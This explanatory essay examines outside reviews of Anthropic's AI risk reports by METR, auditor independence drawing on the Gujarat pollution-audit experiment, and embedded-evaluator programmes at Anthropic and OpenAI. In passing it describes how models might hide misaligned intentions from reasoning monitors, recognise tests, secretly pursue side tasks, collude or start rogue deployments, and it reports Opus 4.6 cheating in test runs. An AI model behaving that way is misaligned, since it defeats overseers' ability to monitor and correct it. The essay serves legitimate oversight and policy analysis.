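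The checklist exposed a mistake that the interview might have missed. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop mentioning bad intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report as a result.

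Anthropic had a mistaken belief about its own training, and an outside reviewer's follow-up question led it to check. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company had lied. Most experiments on accountability test whether people reason better with the information they already have, but here the reviewer's question also led to better information. Still, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had found more such pressure after believing it had removed almost all of it.

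METR still had objections to the final version. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to avoid mentioning misaligned goals almost by instinct, in which case its written reasoning would show no sign of them. The model might also recognise tests without writing that it had. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage.

### A more capable model

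That reason was weaker by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained in its policy log that ruling out a model's ability to automate entry-level AI research had become difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 again put the risk at very low but not negligible.

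METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes access similar to that of the year before: the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic its first draft after two weeks. Its main objection was that Anthropic had tested the model's goals largely with artificial scenarios, without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them as artificial or what difference that made. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic's tests had missed some bad behaviour of this kind, they might also have missed more serious behaviour.

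METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees.

Opus 4.6 scored worryingly well on a test of secretly completing a second task while appearing to do its assigned work. Anthropic told METR privately, but did not say in the public report, that the test had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

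Anthropic sent METR a revised report on March 3. METR then dropped its objection that Anthropic had concentrated on one stage of training when dangerous goals might also arise in others. It also stopped asking for a clearer account, with testable claims, of the abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR still had concerns about tests that the model could recognise, because Anthropic would have needed new experiments to address them.

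METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

The same survey supported a second argument, in the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. That section covers the risk that AI could do research by itself, and that technology, including AI, might then advance too fast for people to control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, and concluded that the risk of a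 catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the claim about entry-level researchers depended mainly on the 16 employees surveyed.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, 11 people thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

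In its March review of the sabotage report, METR accepted that all five people had changed their answers. A few weeks later, it reviewed the automated-research section with access to the survey questions and details of the follow-up, and learned that this was wrong. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

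One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result, but the mistake favoured the company. A smaller mistake did too. Anthropic's report left out the word "modest" from the question's description of improvements to the tools, which made the employees seem to have ruled out more than they had.

METR had more serious concerns about the design of the survey. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%, yet Anthropic used the result to support calling the risk "very low". METR also doubted that employees could judge the question well, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

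The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. It opened with a statement that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key table was labelled as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers could also have biased the result. Suppose four employees misread the question, and two wrongly answered "likely" and two "unlikely". A manager who checks only the "likely" answers will correct the first two mistakes and miss the others. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by asking all 16 people to confirm what they meant. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

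Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out an enormous acceleration, because AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted it to argue this explicitly.

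### What the revisions fixed

METR called an objection "significant" if it introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. The number of significant objections fell after each revision:

| Anthropic's document | When METR's review began | Significant objections before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 | August 2025, ten weeks before publication | 6 | 3 |
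| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 2026, at about the time of publication | 8 | 6 |
| Section on automated research | March 2026, after publication | 5 | 4 |

These counts are rough because some of the objections to the final pilot report were new, and the last row assumes that Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. But the count fell most in the only case where METR saw the argument well before publication. A company can more easily rewrite a draft than correct a report that people have already read.

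In the section on automated research, METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest". METR raised its overall rating of how adequately the report presented its evidence, but it still objected to the survey itself. Anthropic could fix a sentence in minutes, but a better survey would have required collecting new responses. METR recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

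Similarly, in a limited sample of notes from Britain's offshore regulator, only about 10% led to a tangible improvement. METR's recommendations may also have had some practical effect. In March it urged Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. By August, one monitor checked all the written reasoning and answers from the most common agent software for most internal users, and another checked a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. Anthropic may have planned these changes regardless of METR's advice.

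### Right for the wrong reasons

METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had that evidence. It had also run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by late April people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

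The survey may have added little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thought there was a 5% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, and that a survey like this one would give a reassuring result for 95% of models that couldn't and 60% of models that could. A reassuring result should lower her estimate to 3.2%. Now suppose that 99% of incapable models, but only 10% of capable ones, would go months without a credible report of automated research. Months without such a report would lower her estimate from 3.2% to 0.3%, or from 5% to 0.5% if she had never seen the survey.

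Evidence from the months of public use was not yet available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. At that point it had the survey and some other internal evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which it later shared with METR. METR found this additional evidence useful but still thought evidence from outside the company was necessary. So Anthropic had a better case than the one it published, but not a fully convincing one.

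A poor method that gives the right answer once can give the wrong one next time. If Anthropic had surveyed the same 16 people about a much stronger model, and again followed up only with those who gave worrying answers, it might have got the same result. Anthropic soon had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR specified that its agreement did not extend to that model, and Mowshowitz later described the jump from Opus 4.6 as equal to several normal releases.

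### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. The 186-page report addresses misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For these dangers, Anthropic describes its models' abilities and its safeguards, and estimates both the absolute risk and the risk Anthropic adds given that other companies build similar models. Another section discusses problems common to all three, including the company's own process failures. Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats.

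The evidence on automated research was better than in February. In a test called CoBench, Anthropic gives models problems that its staff have already solved and counts how often they identify the cause. It leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The company thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. People can dispute the 85%, but they can use it to see how close a model is, which they could not do with the survey's "<50%". Other evidence was still thin. For example, the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

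Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it raised the rating because it had become less sure of them.

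That is a sensible way to treat an argument with many uncertain steps. But Mowshowitz noticed that one of the report's claims put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be lower than any of its parts. He was inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Nobody can say which label is correct, because the words have no strict definitions. If Anthropic gave each word a probability range, a reviewer could at least check whether the parts were consistent with the whole.

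The company also raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering the eleven-month gap in its filters for contractors. METR had not reviewed that section of the February report, and might have missed the gap anyway because the logs were off too. But a reviewer's question about which traffic bypassed the filters might have prompted the company to look, as the question about training did.

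### Moving thresholds

Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds since February, including one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In April the company clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of its researchers. It said the substance of the policy had not changed significantly. But the threshold is probably harder to reach under this reading, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish training a model.

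The change to the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons matters more. A model used to meet the threshold if it could "significantly help" someone trying to develop such weapons. Now it has to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the danger it is concerned about. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company might have had to say that its models met the threshold.

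Mowshowitz considered the shortage of experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He expects AI companies to work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. He would accept some changes that loosen the rules, but he wants to require much stronger reasons for them, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

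Businesses that change an accounting method often restate the previous year's figures so that investors can compare the two years. Anthropic could similarly have assessed its models against both the old and new wording for one report. An outside reviewer could then have said whether the change affected the result.

### Marking its own work

In the August report, Anthropic admits to failures including a bug that, early in a model's development, trained it to misbehave, AI agents that worked unmonitored on sensitive systems, and filters that repeatedly failed to keep transcripts of deceptive models out of the training data. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same problems. The admissions also bear on the company's own argument. For example, Anthropic relies partly on models' written reasoning to detect misalignment, but admits that it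 accidentally exposed that reasoning to grading during training. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

The company used Claude Mythos 5 to look for this sort of inconsistency. It gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model first disclosed that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it described the draft as candid and largely faithful.

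It also made three criticisms. It said that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that the draft relied on a method for excluding data from training even though the method had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment, when the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. The company published the review along with the report.

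Mythos 5 had broader access to Anthropic's records than any outside reviewer has described having. But readers can trust a favourable review by Mythos 5 only if they already think the model is honest, which is part of what the report is meant to establish. Its criticisms are more useful, because the company could check them and a model trying to protect itself or its maker would have had little reason to make them. The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", which Anthropic could easily have left out of a public report.

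In March, METR advised Anthropic to use several different models for important reviews, to lower the risk that a single model would miss something or that models would collude. The reviewing and monitoring models that Mowshowitz describes are different versions of Claude, which may still miss some of the same problems.

Employees can also check the report. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted version, and many can recognise a misleading passage about their own work. They know more than an outsider, but they also have jobs to protect. A METR staff member spent time at Anthropic testing its monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as serious as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz was reassured at first, then realised this meant Anthropic had already known of worse ones.

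No outside reviewer assessed the argument of the August report as a whole. In February, Anthropic had promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On April 29, two days after METR delivered its criticism of the survey, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used that power by August. The policy did not require a review either, since Anthropic had concluded that none of its models could automate AI research. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one next time at the latest. A reviewer might have caught the inconsistent risk ratings before publication.

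### When the reviewer writes the assessment

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR instead wrote the assessment itself. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies could decide which secrets to disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

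METR assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly resistant to the companies' security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

In the same weeks, METR was reviewing Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, and it agreed that a persistent rogue deployment inside Anthropic contributed little to the expected risk of catastrophe. This is compatible with the pilot's finding, because staff may be able to stop a small rogue deployment before it does much harm, and the pilot also covered other companies' models. But the two findings would leave a reader with very different impressions, because Anthropic had asked how likely a catastrophe was and answered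 "very low", while METR asked in the pilot what agents could already do and got a more alarming answer.

A reviewer who builds her own case can also consider dangers that the company left out. Someone who only works through the company's list can find a fault in every entry and still miss them. In both of its sabotage reviews, METR accepted that if the risk was low for each of Anthropic's listed pathways, it was low overall. Mowshowitz rejected that inference in the August report. He thought the eight pathways were a reasonable list, but that a company's answers to eight problems it has prepared for are little evidence of how it would handle a ninth.

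The invented model scored 56 on a biology test with a threshold of 60. A reviewer who starts with the company's paragraph about biology will probably ask whether another week of elicitation would have raised the score. If she started with the model, she might first check whether it could break out of its test environment, and find that everyone had overlooked a more urgent danger because they were focused on that paragraph.

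Having the auditor write the assessment has drawbacks too. When Anthropic made a specific claim about its training, METR could show that the claim needed correcting, and readers could see who had made the mistake. In the four-company pilot, however, participants could anonymise information about themselves, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The public therefore can't tell which company most needs to improve, or whether any of them changed anything as a result.

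A reviewer could combine the two methods if, before reading the company's argument, she listed the main dangers and the evidence she would want to see. This would add only a few days to an ordinary review. It would also apply a lesson from the accountability experiments, in which people considered more sides of a question if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position.

### One company and one reviewer

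The detailed evidence about revisions comes from one company, Anthropic, and one reviewer, METR. Anthropic invited METR to criticise its reports, which a company expecting a bad review would be less likely to do. The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined METR's pilot, but none of them has published a report like Anthropic's together with METR's objections and its own revisions.

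METR has also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time. Its agreement would be stronger evidence if it had ever disagreed. However, METR did say publicly that the February report's evidence was inadequate, while Anthropic still had a veto over the review. METR wrote that without the evidence it had from outside the report, it would have asked for much more information and might have classed some of its objections as critical.

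Some of these findings probably apply to other companies. Any company will find it easier to change a sentence than to run a new experiment, and an early review leaves more time for both. METR has used a similar assurance checklist with OpenAI, so the method isn't specific to Anthropic, but it does require the company to cooperate. When METR asked about training pressure, Anthropic investigated and reported an answer that weakened its argument. A less willing company could have repeated that the pressure was negligible, and METR would have had no way to prove otherwise.

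METR tentatively plans to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. In the first round, a company could have withdrawn without outsiders knowing it had taken part. The four participants are now public, so outsiders can ask why if one of them is missing from the next report.

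## What changes when a company chooses and pays its auditor?

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, and a company that can choose its reviewer can choose a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed how factories' pollution auditors were assigned and paid.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, a factory chose its own auditor and paid her directly. An auditor who reported that a chimney's emissions exceeded the legal limit risked losing the client to a more lenient auditor.

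Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years and published the results as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half of nearly 500 factories for a four-part reform. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, so the factory couldn't make the payment depend on the result. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

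Under the old rules, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the limit at factories that actually exceeded it. Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories also polluted less.

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because the factories got all three together. Pay for accuracy came a year later, so comparing the two years hints at its effect, but other things may also have changed. Each part also looks weak without the others. If a central pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses her, she has a reason to be lenient. If the regulator assigns her at random but nobody repeats her measurements, she can skip the visit or sell the factory a good result.

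### Why AI risk is harder to re-measure

An engineer who doubts a pollution reading can put the same kind of instrument into the same chimney. A second team could similarly check the invented model's score of 56 by giving the model another 100 laboratory problems of the same difficulty. But about a third of the time, two honest teams would get scores at least 7 points apart by chance, so a regulator who punished an auditor for one such gap would often punish an honest one. Over ten independent tests of this size, the average gap would rarely exceed about 4 points by chance, so the regulator could detect a consistent bias of 8 points.

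Models can also answer differently depending on who appears to be testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they appeared to be working for an AI company's employees. An outsider who repeats a company's test might therefore get a less safe-looking result even if the company tested honestly, whereas in Gujarat a gap in that direction suggested that the auditor had lied.

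The timing of a check also matters more for AI. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A repeat check just before release would have come too late, however honest the evaluators were.

Nobody can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is very low, which is the claim readers care about most. A regulator could still order repeat checks of smaller claims, such as a test score, the share of AI agents under monitoring, or whether a filter was switched on for every customer. If a report makes 30 such claims and five are false, a second team that checks six at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. However, paying auditors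 for accuracy on these claims would give them little reason to look for hazards the report doesn't mention.

### Capture and its lookalikes

Auditor capture means that an auditor comes to serve the interests of the company she is supposed to check. She may want the next contract, hope for a job there or like the people. She can serve the company without lying, by asking easier questions and accepting the first answer.

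An auditor can also miss a problem for reasons unrelated to loyalty, and changing who pays her won't fix those. The table shows how four explanations apply to the model that scored 56 against a threshold of 60.

| Explanation | What the auditor does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Notices that the score was still rising and leaves it out, to keep the client | Someone else chooses and pays her |
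| Incompetence | Doesn't know that more elicitation can raise a score | Training, or a better auditor |
| Lack of access | Asks for the results of each round, and the company refuses | A legal or contractual right to see them |
| Shared assumptions | Believes, as the company does, that the 100 problems are a good stand-in for weapon-making | An auditor with a different background |

The pattern of mistakes can help to distinguish the influence of payment from incompetence, shared assumptions and lack of access. An incompetent auditor should make mistakes in both directions, whereas the false readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. Shared assumptions also produce errors that favour the company, but those errors should persist if someone else paid the auditor. An auditor without access can at least say what she didn't see, if her contract allows it.

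In practice the explanations overlap. A company that wants a favourable report can choose an honest auditor because she doesn't understand language models and is likely to make mistakes. A captured auditor may also never ask for documents that an independent one would demand.

Auditors can lose their independence through friendship as well as money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they have to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to interview engineers for months without coming to like some of them. A central fund would not prevent that. Rotating auditors might, though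 each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

### Writing for a lenient auditor

A lenient auditor can lower the quality of a safety analysis before she reads it. Suppose another week of elicitation would delay the launch and cost the company $2 million. If an auditor later finds that testing was unfinished, the company must withdraw the model for a month, which costs $10 million. With a strict auditor, who has a 60% chance of noticing, skipping the week costs an expected $6 million, so the company runs the tests. With a lenient auditor, who has a 10% chance, the expected cost is $1 million, so the company saves money by skipping them.

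The author then writes "The model did not reach our threshold", which is true. She may not know that another week of work could have made it false, because nobody did that work. An auditor who arrives later finds no sign of a suppressed result. That is why it matters so much for AI that the factories changed what they did when they expected honest reports. The evidence is indirect, since the Gujarat auditors wrote the reports themselves, while AI companies write their own analyses and auditors check them.

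When a company chooses its auditor, the author also knows what her reader thinks. In the experiments on accountability, people were most self-critical when they did not know their audience's views and had not yet taken a position. A company that hires the same friendly firm every year removes that uncertainty. If a regulator told the company in January that it would pick one of five auditors at random in June, the author would have to prepare for the strictest. But an auditor picked in June couldn't comment on the drafts in March, when the company could still run new experiments.

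There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose their auditors. They know which evaluators understand their systems, and a company that wants the public to believe its report has a reason to hire an auditor known for being strict. If readers could tell strict auditors from lenient ones, a lenient auditor's approval would be worth little, and companies might compete to hire the strict ones. This probably works best when auditors publish detailed findings, including some that embarrass their clients. If the law requires only that an audit exists, letting companies choose works badly, because the cheapest approval satisfies the law as well as any other.

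### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. Deadlines followed on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

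The accord could make outside auditing normal at companies that have done little of it, and it applies more than a year before the Illinois audits begin. But the companies hire the auditors, who have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise without receiving any findings. The four-week deadline for signing also favours auditors the company already knows, because it leaves little time to compare candidates or negotiate over access and publication.

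### Anthropic's paid evaluator

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company had chosen the consulting firm Accenture to do this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. The evaluators will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

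Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. The lack of other funding is a reasonable excuse for starting this way, since the alternative might be no embedded evaluator at all.

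Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic may be a bigger conflict of interest than its evaluation fee. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on it, according to Anthropic (2025). A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. A pooled fund would replace the evaluation fee but would not remove this conflict. A regulator that assigned auditors would probably assign Accenture to a different AI company.

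Accenture does have some advantages. It is big enough to survive losing one client, which a small evaluator might not be. Its experience of how businesses use AI may help it notice problems that a research group would miss. Its other clients would also have reason to be angry if it approved a model that later harmed them.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord.

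Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week assessment, on site from early December, of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce writes the report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

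Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Under the publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

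That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer may be mistaken about a project she doesn't work on. It also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that the team stopped elicitation because of the launch date. If no document records that reason, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it.

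Critics mostly object to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about her manager is unlikely to come forward under that rule. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Nightingale researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

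OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible groups to do valuable work, but that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. The restrictions limit the assessors' access more than they compromise their independence, and a short stay with few conversations might even make assessors less likely to become friends with staff.

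Refusing payment removes only one source of pressure on Transluce. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. For a research group, access to unreleased models can be worth more than a fee. Transluce's promise to publish the requests OpenAI refuses is a partial safeguard, because OpenAI's reputation would suffer somewhat if it punished a critical report.

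Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check.

### Who controls publication?

Even an honest auditor is of little use to outsiders if the company can edit what she publishes. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over publication in private negotiations, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators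 work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

The worry about secrets is legitimate, because an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic could take valuable knowledge about training methods without copying any files. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk, as another person told Reuters. One example is the estimate of training compute that Anthropic withheld from its pilot sabotage report. Having an employee in the room would protect secrets but discourage other employees from speaking frankly.

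Both companies disputed parts of this account, and Stan (2026) summarises their replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

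Anthropic's exception for new firms is understandable, since a newcomer may misread a test. But a new firm is also the most anxious to be hired again, and it has no record of past criticism for readers to judge it by. Anthropic could instead publish a reply beside the report, so readers could see both the alleged mistake and the correction.

The terms of OpenAI's November pilot largely match what the company told Reuters. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit than the redactions. The models in the Hugging Face incident were in internal testing, so an evaluator who found a similar danger under Transluce's terms could tell the board committee but not the public.

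*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but is harder to justify for a flaw in the company's reasoning. In both cases the final report should describe the original problem and the repair, or readers will think the company got it right the first time.

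### Which remedies copy the reform?

Several proposals would make AI auditors more independent. Most of them copy one part of the Gujarat reform at best.

| Proposal | Part of the reform it copies | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits, as in the FRONTIER Act | None by itself | A company hires the most lenient auditor the law allows |
| A pooled or government fund | Payment from a central pool | The company still chooses who gets the money |
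| Accredited auditors | None by itself | Auditors on the approved list compete to be lenient |
| An industry standards body | Potentially all four | The companies that run it prefer weak rules |
| Rival companies test each other's models | Something close to repeat checks | Rivals go easy on each other, or steal secrets |

According to CBS News, OpenAI had supported state laws before, but the audits in the FRONTIER Act are the first federal requirement for outside assessment that it has backed. A legal requirement would stop companies from avoiding audits altogether, but it wouldn't make the audits honest. Gujarat's factories were already required to submit audits when false reports were common there. The honesty of the audits will depend largely on whether the final law lets a company choose and dismiss its auditor.

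A pooled fund would be easiest to set up if the government charged every large AI company a fixed levy. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a bad report. The levy would also have to cover the cost of thorough work, since an auditor who loses money on every extra day of testing will test for fewer days.

Accreditation mainly addresses incompetence. California's new registry of AI auditors could help a company avoid a firm that doesn't understand elicitation, but nobody can use it to tell which competent firms are lenient unless somebody repeats part of their work. Repeat checks would make accreditation much more useful, because an auditor with a long record of errors in her clients' favour could lose her licence.

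Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The discussions follow an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggesting a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could assign auditors, collect a levy, order repeat checks and set fees according to accuracy. But its members would all benefit from rules that don't delay launches, and they share many assumptions about which dangers matter. Outsiders would need real power over its decisions, particularly the choice of auditors.

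Elon Musk has proposed that leading companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to do this and a motive to find faults. But they would see each other's unreleased products, and two companies that test each other every year might soon agree to soften their criticism.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. Specific claims would make repeat checks much easier, because a second team would know what to test. Apollo sells evaluation services and would benefit from a larger market for them, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. However, the developer's list of claims may omit an important danger.

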